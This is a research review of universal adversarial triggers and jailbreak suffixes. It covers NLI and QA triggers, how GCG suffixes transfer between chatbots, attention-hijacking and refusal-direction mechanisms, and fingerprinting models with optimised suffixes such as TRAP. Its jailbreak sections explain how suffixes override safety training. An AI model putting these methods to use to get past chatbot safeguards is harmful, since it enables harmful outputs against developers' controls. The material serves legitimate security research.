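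Wallace and colleagues ranked all SNLI words in this way and looked up 30 trigger words, ten for each target label. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, and 23 of the 30 were above the 95th percentile for their label. All ten contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile, but five of the ten entailment triggers were below the 85th. One of those five, "conspicuous", was at the 22nd, so word counts don't explain why the search chose it.

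They also ran the test in reverse. Instead of searching for triggers, they took words with very high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The DA model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is stronger evidence than the ranking, because the dataset's statistics predicted which words would make the model fail.

The models had learned more than the artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an easy part, the hypotheses that their word counter labelled correctly, and a hard part, the rest. DA and ESIM scored about 92% on the easy part and still reached 69% and 71% on the hard part, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. A trigger that works on 99% of inputs may therefore expose only one of the patterns the model relies on, and that pattern may not decide most of its ordinary answers.

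Changing how people collect the data changes the artefact. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several collection methods and found weaker links between words and labels in two that started from pairs of similar sentences. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two large models that saw only the hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. SNLI still has its artefacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its main signs of contradiction.

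### Why entailment was hard to induce

The five words that most reduced accuracy on contradictions made the DA model label more of them as neutral. The model wrongly labelled 5.10% of contradictions as entailment before the attack, and a smaller share with each of the five words added.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that a different shortcut causes this, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that uses it predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the premise's words. For example, it would predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". In MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, 2,158 training examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues wrote test sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. DA and ESIM, the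 two designs that Wallace and colleagues attacked, got almost all of them wrong.

The same habit helps a model on SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the others.

A trigger can't exploit this, because to increase the overlap it would have to repeat words from the premise, and the premise is different every time. A fixed extra word usually lowers the overlap, which may also partly explain why a word like "championship" so easily moved examples away from entailment. The explanation fits the results well, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it directly. If it is right, a model can have a strong and general habit that no universal trigger will reveal, because the habit concerns the relation between two parts of the input.

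### What the SQuAD triggers exploited

The dataset's statistics were much less helpful in explaining the reading comprehension triggers. Wallace and colleagues took the four words on either side of each correct answer and computed their PMI with the question type. "Because" had the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But the trigger also contains "how", which never occurs in that position in the data.

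They then built triggers at random from the ten highest-ranked words for each type and kept the best of twenty. These succeeded on 0% of "why" questions, 25.5% of "who", 29.1% of "when" and 19.9% of "where". These rates are only slightly better than those of the false answer alone, and far below those of the optimised triggers. Someone with the dataset and no model could have written a highly effective trigger for SNLI, but not for SQuAD.

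The researchers next examined type matching, a model's tendency to choose any phrase of the kind the question asks for, such as a date for "when". They cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. The success rate rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where", and to 96.0% for "why". They concluded that the models are heavily biased towards answers that appear to fit the question type.

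The figures are striking, but the test does not separate two habits, choosing an answer of the expected type and choosing one surrounded by words from the question. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) describes a heuristic that combines them. Each trigger contains its own question word, and one version of the "who" trigger ends with "who who who". When the entire question is "who?", a name next to that word satisfies both parts of the heuristic, and nothing in the real paragraph is likely to match as well.

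The question word alone is also a poor guide to what BiDAF normally answers. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first word of each SQuAD question. It found the exact answer 7.0% of the time, against 67.9% with the full question. The near-perfect rates therefore describe what the model does when it has almost nothing else to go on. The rates for full questions, 31.6% to 48.3%, better measure how far the habit can mislead it in ordinary use.

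Testing the false answer alone separates the two habits somewhat better. A bare "january 2014" captured 28.6% of "when" questions, so a date in the right place accounts for much of the trigger's effect. The bare answer to "why" captured only 0.6%, so the surrounding words must account for nearly all of the effect on those questions.

Shuffling the trigger's tokens supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues kept the false answer in place and rearranged the words around it ten times. They had optimised these triggers on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting weights, so some of the original rates are lower than before.

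| Order of the surrounding words | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 31.6% | 34.4% | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| Shuffled, average of ten | 1.7% | 27.8% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Shuffled, best of ten | 6.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 40.8% |

Their summary, that word order matters but several orders work, fits some triggers better than others. The "who" and "where" triggers kept about four-fifths of their effect when their words were shuffled, so for these questions the model responds largely to which words are nearby. The "why" trigger almost stopped working when shuffled. In its original order, "because" and a colon stand directly before the false answer, and most shuffles would move them away. Moving the whole "why" trigger to the end of the paragraph raised its success to 37.4%, while the same move cut "who" from 34.4% to 13.5%, so the model evidently handled different types of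 question in different ways.

### Model, data or training run?

The claim about global behaviour is best supported for SNLI, where a known pattern in the data predicts new triggers, and partly supported for SQuAD. For the film reviews and GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues showed a reliable effect but did not explain the pattern behind it.

Even a clear pattern may not be specific to the model tested. A trigger can work because of a behaviour that models of a certain design tend to learn, a bias in the training data, or a quirk of one training run. Researchers can't tell these causes apart by testing a single model, but they can by training many.

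In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. On ordinary test examples, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of labels on average, and there were 526 examples out of 9,815 that all the models got wrong. The models differed much more on some unusual examples. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

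The 526 shared errors are evidence about BERT, MultiNLI or the difficulty of the examples (some of which have doubtful labels), but they can't be used to distinguish these models from one another. The swapped sentences are more useful for that, to a degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one that relied on the words alone. If the groups were equal in size, knowing a model's group would still leave 50 candidates.

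All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. A behaviour that varies among them might identify one fine-tuned model and its own descendants, but it would not help to recognise BERT's descendants in general.

A pattern can also come from the search. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined AutoPrompt, which uses the search method of Wallace and colleagues to find prompts that draw facts out of BERT. AutoPrompt's prompt for asking what position a person held contained "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". BERT answered "bishop" to this prompt for every person in the test. "Bishop" was a common answer in the examples used for the search, and the search had found a string that produced it.

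Zhong and colleagues divided the facts into those a model could guess from patterns in the search examples and those it could not. Compared with handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt raised accuracy on the guessable facts from 41.5% to 68.2%, but on the others only from 24.3% to 26.7%. When they replaced BERT's embeddings with random numbers, AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. When they randomised every weight, AutoPrompt failed, but their own method, which optimises embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens, still produced some correct answers. A network with random weights contains no factual knowledge, so those answers must have come from the examples used in the search.

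### Explaining a model and identifying it

We can't learn anything about what the random network has learned from a string that controls it, because the network hasn't been trained. But a second network with different random weights would presumably respond differently to the same string, so the string might identify the first network fairly well.

By contrast, "nobody" explains a great deal about SNLI models but can't be used to identify any one of them. If the DA model stands in for a perfect copy of itself, and a "response" means that an entailed hypothesis loses its correct label, the copy's response rate is 99.85%. The rate is 99.50% for a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which the search had not used. The conferrability score of Lukas and colleagues is then 0.9985 × (1 − 0.9950), or about 0.005 out of 1. The "who" trigger for SQuAD explains less but scores higher, at about 0.42,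 because it succeeded on 48.3% of questions for BiDAF and on an average of 13.8% for three other models. Both scores are far below the 0.95 that Lukas and colleagues required.

Studying reading comprehension and identifying a particular model call for different trigger searches. Wallace and colleagues treated a trigger's dependence on one model as overfitting, so they optimised on two copies of BiDAF at once to reduce it. This lowered the success of the "who" trigger on the original BiDAF from 48.3% to 34.4%. Some of the lost success probably came from peculiarities of the first copy's weights. Those peculiarities are unwanted in a study of reading comprehension, but they may be all that is useful to an owner looking for a signature of their model.

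Independent training by different companies doesn't guarantee different habits either. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral each write a version of SNLI from the instructions given to its crowd workers. All three favoured telltale words. Without seeing the premises, a classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of SNLI's own. Like the crowd workers, the models often wrote a contradiction by describing an incompatible activity, but they chose different activities. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 contradictions, while Mistral preferred "sitting on a bench". The shared strategy explains why the hypotheses are easy to classify, but only the choice of activity gives any hint of which model wrote them.

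## Why do some triggers work on many models and others on only one?

The word "nobody" misled several inference models because they had all learned the same pattern from the same dataset. The gibberish that works on chatbots is harder to explain. Researchers know more about how one fixed string can override many different inputs to a model than about why it sometimes does the same to a second model with different weights. This is because they can study overriding inside a single model by interfering with its calculations.

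### The geometric account

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues offered an early explanation in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* A model turns every text into lists of numbers, or points in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. Subhash and colleagues conjecture that a trigger lands in the same region as the search's target texts, so the model would continue the gibberish as if it were a meaningful sentence from there. Their conjecture explains less clearly why the user's own words don't move the input out of that region.

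They tested the idea on the smallest GPT-2, using the trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found for racist text. They compared it with nine groups of sentences, including the original targets, racist sentences that the search had not used, and harmless sentences on other subjects. For each sentence, they averaged the numbers in the model's final layer, then reduced the 768 averages to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. The trigger was closest on average to the two racist groups. This held for reductions to between 3 and 250 dimensions and for four ways of measuring distance.

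This shows where the trigger lies but not that its position causes the output. The final layer reflects what the model is about to write, so a string that makes GPT-2 write racist text would probably lie near racist text however it worked. ChatGPT also wrote most of the harmless sentences, so some of the distance may reflect style. Two other triggers, for the flat Earth theory and for opposition to vaccines, lay close to sentences on both sides of their subjects, and GPT-2's continuations also took both sides, so a trigger's position seems to indicate a topic better than an opinion.

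Subhash and colleagues also tried triggers on two other models, but did not test the geometry on them. On DistilBERT, a small classifier of film reviews, ten-token triggers cut accuracy from 89.2% to 0.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 1.6% on negative ones. The GPT-2 trigger also worked unchanged on another company's model, Meta's text generator OPT-350M, where it again produced racist text, though the paper gives no success rate.

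They also put the trigger's four words in all 24 possible orders. Five of the six orders ending with the name of the racial group produced coherent racist text, but only one of the other 18 did. When they replaced the last word with each of 100 random English words, only five gave offensive results. Much of the effect therefore depends on ending the trigger with one meaningful word, which the geometric account doesn't predict.

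### How a suffix takes over the prompt

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal calculations and measured the effect on its answers. Most of these experiments were on jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token position and update it layer by layer. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. A chatbot's software wraps each message in fixed marker tokens, the last few of which come between the user's message and the answer. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the numbers at the last marker's position, so a suffix can influence that token only through attention.

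In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to optimise 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful request, and then tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Optimising for a single request therefore produced some universality across requests.

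They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The attacks almost always failed when the path to the final markers was blocked, but only occasionally when other paths were. Even when the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer themselves, blocking the path to the final markers stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix must do more than make the model begin with "Sure".

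The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the final markers from the successful attack into the failed one made the model comply in most cases. The information that reaches the markers is therefore necessary for these attacks to work, and usually sufficient.

To measure how far a suffix controls the last marker, they split the attention output there into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If c is the suffix's contribution and y is the total, the suffix's dominance is

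(c · y) / (y · y).

Suppose the suffix contributes (2, 1) and the request contributes (0, 1), so y is (2, 2). The suffix's dominance is (4 + 2) / 8 = 0.75 and the request's is (0 + 2) / 8 = 0.25. The scores for all parts of the prompt always add to 1.

GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution shrank. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in layer 20. The trend persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on attempts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't just another measure of success.

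A correlation of 0.55 leaves much unexplained, but two interventions support a causal role. Ben-Tov and colleagues first found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the final markers and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of a set of GCG attacks fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on Qwen 2.5 and to 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tests fell by about two points or less. They then rewarded attention from the suffix to the markers during the search. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5.

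This is the best available explanation of why one string can work on many inputs. If the suffix supplies most of what reaches the last marker, changing the rest of the prompt makes little difference. Subhash and colleagues had looked for unusual attention to triggers in DistilBERT and found nothing conclusive. But they examined a classifier, and they looked only at attention weights, whereas dominance also depends on what the attention carries.

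### The push away from refusal

The content that the suffix delivers matters as well as the amount. In many chatbots, researchers can compute a refusal direction by averaging the model's internal state over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Adding this vector to the state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a is the state for a request alone, a′ the state once the suffix is there and r the refusal direction, the suffix's push away from refusal is

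a · r − a′ · r.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chatbots, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They measured how strongly each suffix pushed the model's activations away from its refusal direction. With other measured features at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 1B and by between 21 and 37 on the other three models. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation, so a suffix can work on a request that is unlike the one it was made for.

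These are correlations, and the corresponding interventions had small effects. When Ball and colleagues added the push to the search objective on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell at some others.

The two mechanisms are compatible. A suffix that crowds out the request also keeps the model from detecting how harmful the request is, which would weaken its tendency to refuse. But only the attention mechanism is likely to matter for most signatures, because a trigger that makes a chatbot choose a particular number, for example, has no refusal to overcome. These experiments did not test whether such a trigger dominates the final markers in the same way.

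### Similar disruption, different failures

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for strings that disrupt a model without choosing any particular wrong output. For each of 14,824 ordinary instructions, they recorded the token with which the model would normally begin its answer. A second language model then proposed short pieces of text, and they scored each one by how much less probable it made that token:

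−log p(usual first token, with the text) + log p(usual first token, without it).

The researchers tested each candidate only on the instruction that had prompted it. For each of four models, they took the highest-scoring candidate and added it unchanged to every question in nine benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to following instructions. The models' benchmark scores fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Annotators then sorted 250 of each model's new failures by type.

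| Model | Average change in score (points) | Most common failure | Share of failures reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −66.5 | answer collapses into a few words | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −45.9 | wrong format | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −27.9 | long text off the subject | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.5 | well-formed but wrong answer | 61.2% |

Each model in the table had its own string, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the string or treat the third column as a set of signatures. The string clearly affects how a model fails. Wu, Feng and colleagues also sorted the outputs automatically for 24 pairs of model and string, with six strings for each model. In 19 pairs, one kind of output made up at least 70% of the failures, but when they pooled the six strings for each model, the largest kind made up only 20% to 48%. A fair comparison would put the same string into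 all four models. If they failed at similar rates but in different ways, the exact wrong answer would identify a model better than the fact that it had failed.

### The first tests of transfer

In an early test by Wallace and colleagues, triggers worked at least as well on a new model as on the two used to find them. The triggers were optimised for sentence pairs on two models, then tested on a third, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings. The five best words for entailed hypotheses lowered accuracy by an average of 89 points on each of the two target models and by 90 on the third. The five best for contradictions lowered it by 8 and 18 points on the targets and by 19 on the third. But all three models were trained on SNLI, and these words exploit SNLI's artefacts, so the result is evidence of a shared dataset more than of a general weakness.

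The triggers for reading comprehension relied less on simple word statistics and transferred less well. Wallace and colleagues tried them on three models not used in the search: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. The first figure in each cell of this table is the success rate of a trigger optimised on one copy of BiDAF, and the second is that of a trigger optimised on two copies with different random starting weights.

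| Question | BiDAF (target) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% / 31.6% | 14.2% / 14.2% | 49.7% / 49.7% | 20.6% / 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% / 34.4% | 21.9% / 28.9% | 4.2% / 7.3% | 15.4% / 33.5% |
| When | 44.0% / 39.4% | 20.8% / 25.1% | 31.4% / 24.8% | 18.0% / 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7% / 42.9% | 9.4% / 14.4% | 5.9% / 30.7% | 9.4% / 8.4% |

For "why" questions, searching with one copy of the model and searching with two returned the same trigger. For the other question types, using two copies improved transfer in seven of nine cases, sometimes greatly and sometimes by less than a point, but always reduced success on the original target. Some of the transfer may also come from the false answers themselves, since some of them had worked on BiDAF without any surrounding words.

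Deleting words from a trigger had a similar effect. Every deletion made the trigger weaker on BiDAF, but some deletions raised its success on the ELMo version from 49.7% to 72.9% for "why" and from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where". Wallace and colleagues chose these deletions by querying the ELMo version, so an attacker without access to the second model might not get the same gain. But the result suggests that a single trigger can contain some tokens that exploit behaviour the models share and others that help only on the model used in the search.

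A text-generation trigger found on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 worked almost as well on the 345-million-parameter version. It led to explicitly racist text in 63% of samples from the smaller model and 58% from the larger.

### Aligned chatbots

Zou and colleagues claimed much wider transfer in the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open chatbots, and reported that the suffixes also made other companies' chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, comply with harmful requests. According to Meade and colleagues, these results led to a belief that such triggers transfer universally.

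They tested that belief in 2024. They rebuilt three of the sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, optimised three triggers on each set, and tried the triggers on 13 open chatbots. They measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answered, compared with the same requests without the trigger. The triggers transferred inconsistently. Those from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets worked on Guanaco-7B, but Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling showed no average rise.

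Developers had trained the most resistant models for safety with preference optimisation, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse answers. Chatbots that had only learned to imitate good answers were much easier to control. On those chatbots, a trigger that worked on the requests used in the search usually worked on new kinds of request too. These triggers were universal over inputs without transferring reliably to other models.

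Searching directly on the resistant models did not help. Triggers optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and triggers optimised on the 13B model failed on the 7B model, although the two come from the same family. The second failure is weaker evidence about transfer, because triggers optimised on the 13B model raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points even on that model.

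Meade and colleagues do not think their findings contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used a stricter judge than Zou and colleagues, who had counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They stress that triggers that transfer to the resistant models may exist, but claim that GCG does not find them in most runs and that the triggers it does find do not transfer to most other models.

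*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar result for optimised strings hidden in emails and documents that AI agents read while carrying out a task. Strings optimised over many tasks also worked on new tasks and in new settings, but those optimised on small open models did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5. Attacks that a second copy of GPT-5 wrote for it still succeeded about 5% of the time.

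### What predicts transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared all pairs of 20 open models from three families, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. The prompts came from 33 methods, such as role play and translation into rare languages, and most were not optimised strings.

To measure how similar two models are, researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal space. The similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. For example, if only three neighbours were counted and a prompt had A, B and C in one model and A, B and D in the other, the models would share two of its four links, giving a similarity of 0.5 for that prompt.

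A prompt was more likely to work on a second model the more strongly it worked on the first and the more similar the two models were. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but dissimilar pairs varied widely. This suggests that high similarity is almost enough for a prompt to transfer, but that transfer can also happen without it.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar by fine-tuning a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. With 100 neighbours per prompt, that is an increase from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours on average. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs they tried, and so did GCG suffixes optimised on the student. Fine-tuning changes more than similarity, so other changes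 could also have contributed, but the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful request.

The result may also help to explain why the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna, one of the models they used to optimise the suffixes, had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on those two models.

Similarity between models is a much poorer guide to transfer when the attacks are GCG strings and the models come from different families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared another similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, with rates of GCG transfer among 13 models. The rank correlation was +0.91 within families but −0.34 between families, where more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The two studies used different attacks, prompts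 and layers, any of which could account for the disagreement.

Between model families, how easily the target can be jailbroken may matter more than how similar the two models are. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, transferred to the more compliant Qwen 2.5 much better than Qwen's transferred to Llama. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The resistance that Meade and colleagues found in preference-trained models also fits the idea that the target's own resistance matters.

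Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by training a model so that its internal states on harmful prompts moved away from those of another model. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of attacks from other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. This drop doesn't by itself show that shared structure causes transfer, because the same training also moved the model's states towards refusal. Pushing the states apart without the other training objectives also stopped nearly all attacks, but at that strength it garbled the model's answers even to harmless prompts, which could by itself explain why the attacks failed. The full method also reduced the success of attacks optimised directly on the altered model in 21 of 25 tests, so at least part of the gain must come from general resistance rather than from a loss of similarity.

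### Transfer that follows descent

To serve as a signature, a trigger must work on the protected model and models derived from it, but not on other models. A trigger that transfers more widely produces false matches, while one that works only on an exact set of weights would miss fine-tuned copies.

Most studies of transfer don't measure this directly, because they group models by family, which usually means by developer. The two sizes of GPT-2 belong to one family, but neither was derived from the other's weights. If we use the smaller model in place of a perfect copy of itself, the conferrability of the GPT-2 trigger is 0.63 × (1 − 0.58), or about 0.26 out of 1. By the same reasoning, the failure of triggers to transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B limits an attacker but helps an owner identify their model, provided that the trigger works well on that model and still works on models derived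 from it.

The triggers optimised on Vicuna show how hard it can be to interpret a match. They worked on Guanaco-7B, which is related to Vicuna because both descend from Meta's Llama models. Some also worked on MPT-7B-Chat, which is unrelated to Vicuna. An owner of Vicuna who relied on these triggers might have wrongly accused the makers of Guanaco and MPT of copying it.

These triggers were poorly suited to identifying a model because they aimed to make it comply with a request, which any chatbot can do. An arbitrary answer that the model would almost never give otherwise, like those Wu and colleagues choose for their multiple-choice questions, should produce fewer accidental matches. Angell and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreaks were the most likely to transfer, so a trigger optimised as far as possible may also be more likely to work on independent models.

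False matches can also arise because some models are easier to control than others. A trigger that fails on resistant models may still work on an independent model that is easy to control, so an owner who sets the threshold using only resistant models will underestimate the false positive rate. The comparison set should include models that are at least as easy to control as the suspect model.

Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that training one model on another's answers can make the two share vulnerabilities even when they share no weights. This is the hardest case for an owner who has to prove that someone took the weights, because the owner would have to rule out such training as the cause of the shared vulnerabilities.

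Fine-tuned copies are the derived models an owner most needs to recognise, and it may be possible to predict which triggers will still work on them. *One Leak Away* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, reports that a simple weighted sum of a pretrained model's internal activations gives information about whether an attack will still work after fine-tuning. If the same is true of harmless triggers, an owner could choose durable ones by examining only the protected model.

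## Can a trigger identify a model and its fine-tuned versions?

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an unidentified language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later confirmed from its weights that the leaked model derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Mistral would therefore want to know whether the file is exactly its model, while Meta would want to know whether it derives from Llama 2.

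The two founding methods for identifying models with optimised strings appeared in 2024, and both papers cite the leak. Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP (Targeted Random Adversarial Prompt) to test whether an unknown model is a particular known one. In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise a model's fine-tuned versions.

### Asking the model directly

Gubri and colleagues first tried simpler approaches, the simplest of which was to ask a chatbot which model it is. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B chat answered correctly. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B said it was BlenderBot 3.0, a Meta chatbot, and two other open models said they were OpenAI models. These errors probably occurred because developers had fine-tuned the models on text from other chatbots, including statements in which those chatbots identified themselves. Even a correct answer is easy to change.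 GPT-4 Turbo said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, when the system prompt stated this.

They next asked each model 10,000 times for a random string of four digits. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, so the number a model gives most often might serve as its signature. But Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B all gave "1234" every time, so that answer can't identify any of them. Llama 2 13B chat's most common answer was more distinctive, but it varied with the system prompt. It was "4529" under the default prompt, "4289" under three others and "8273" under one for a marketing assistant.

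The third approach was to measure the perplexity of the suspect model's text under the protected model, since a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to another model's. But the perplexities of the protected model's texts and other models' texts overlapped considerably. The best prompts also varied by model, with medical questions working better than the others for identifying Llama 2 7B chat but worse for Guanaco-7B. TRAP gave a better trade-off between true and false positives in every comparison except one, and it needed only a few digits of output, while the perplexity test used up to 512 tokens.

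### How TRAP works

TRAP keeps the request for a random number and adds a string that makes the protected model choose a particular one. For a four-digit number, the owner does the following:

1. Draw a target number at random, such as 8152.
2. Write the request "Write a random string composed of 4 digits", tell the model to reply with the string alone, and add 20 tokens to the end.
3. Run GCG on those 20 tokens for 1,500 steps to make the protected model's reply begin "Sure, here is a random string of 4 digits: 8152". Ban tokens that could spell out the number, and keep the suffix with the lowest loss.
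4. Send the request and the suffix to the suspect model, and check whether the first four-digit answer is 8152.

Gubri and colleagues repeated this for 100 numbers, producing 100 suffixes for each protected model. Zou and colleagues had used 500 steps in their jailbreak searches, but TRAP's best suffixes came after about 1,200 steps on average, so the longer search found better ones. It probably also fitted them more closely to one set of weights, which helps in testing a model's identity, though it is a drawback in a jailbreak.

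The team protected three open chatbots in turn. They collected ten answers to each suffix from the protected model and from nine others, which included larger versions of these three chatbots, two OpenAI models and two versions of Claude.

| Digits | Protected model | Hit rate on that model | Highest hit rate on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 2 7B chat | 99.3% | 2.1% (Guanaco-7B) |
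| 3 | Guanaco-7B | 100% | 0.1% (GPT-4, Claude Instant) |
| 3 | Vicuna-7B | 96.0% | 4.0% (Guanaco-7B) |
| 4 | Llama 2 7B chat | 95.2% | 1.0% (Guanaco-7B) |
| 4 | Guanaco-7B | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 0% |
| 5 | Llama 2 7B chat | 76.8% | 0% |
| 5 | Guanaco-7B | 96.0% | 0% |
| 5 | Vicuna-7B | 75.5% | 0.1% (Claude 2.1) |

A longer number makes an accidental match less likely but is also harder for the protected model to reproduce exactly. Four digits is a reasonable compromise, with hit rates of 95.2% to 100% and reported false positive rates of at most 0.20%. The hit rates exclude replies that contain no valid number. Llama 2 gave 13 such replies in 1,000 at four digits, and counting them as misses would lower its hit rate from 95.2% to 94.0%.

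The suffixes also distinguished Vicuna-7B from Guanaco-7B, although both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's first Llama model. No four-digit suffix for one worked on the other.

### Why false positives can exceed chance

There are 10,000 four-digit strings, so an unrelated model should match the target with probability 1/10,000, or 0.01%. This is true even if the model strongly prefers some numbers. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers x. The owner draws the target uniformly at random, so the probability of a match is

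Σ p(x) × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,

because the probabilities p(x) add up to 1. A model that always answers "1234" matches only if the owner happened to draw 1234.

The calculation assumes that the suffix does not affect how likely an unrelated model is to give the target number. This assumption can fail if the suffix hints at the number or exploits something both models have learned. Gubri and colleagues therefore report the chance rate or the observed rate, whichever is larger. The four-digit figure of 0.01% for Guanaco and Vicuna is the chance rate, because no other model gave a target number in 9,000 answers for either.

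For Llama 2, the observed rate was higher. Guanaco-7B gave the target in 1.0% of its answers and the other four open models never did, which averages to the reported 0.20%. Guanaco would produce ten matches in 1,000 answers if it responded to a single suffix with the target all ten times, and that could be luck. The four-digit tests paired 300 suffixes with nine other models each, for 2,700 pairs. If every model always gave the same answer to the same suffix, the chance of at least one accidental match would be about 24% (1 − 0.9999²⁷⁰⁰).

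Chance explains the three-digit results less well. Averaged over all pairs, other models gave the target in about 0.35% of answers, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance.

An owner has to measure the false positive rate on real models instead of calculating it from the number of digits in the target. Repeating one suffix adds little evidence, because an unrelated model that matches once by accident may match every time. Testing several suffixes, each with its own random target, gives better evidence.

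### Keeping the answer out of the suffix

The list of banned words is much longer than the ten digits. Gubri and colleagues compiled 445 words that could indicate a number, including number words in six languages, months, days of the week, and shapes such as "triangle". They also banned Roman numerals. The ban removed 432 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary.

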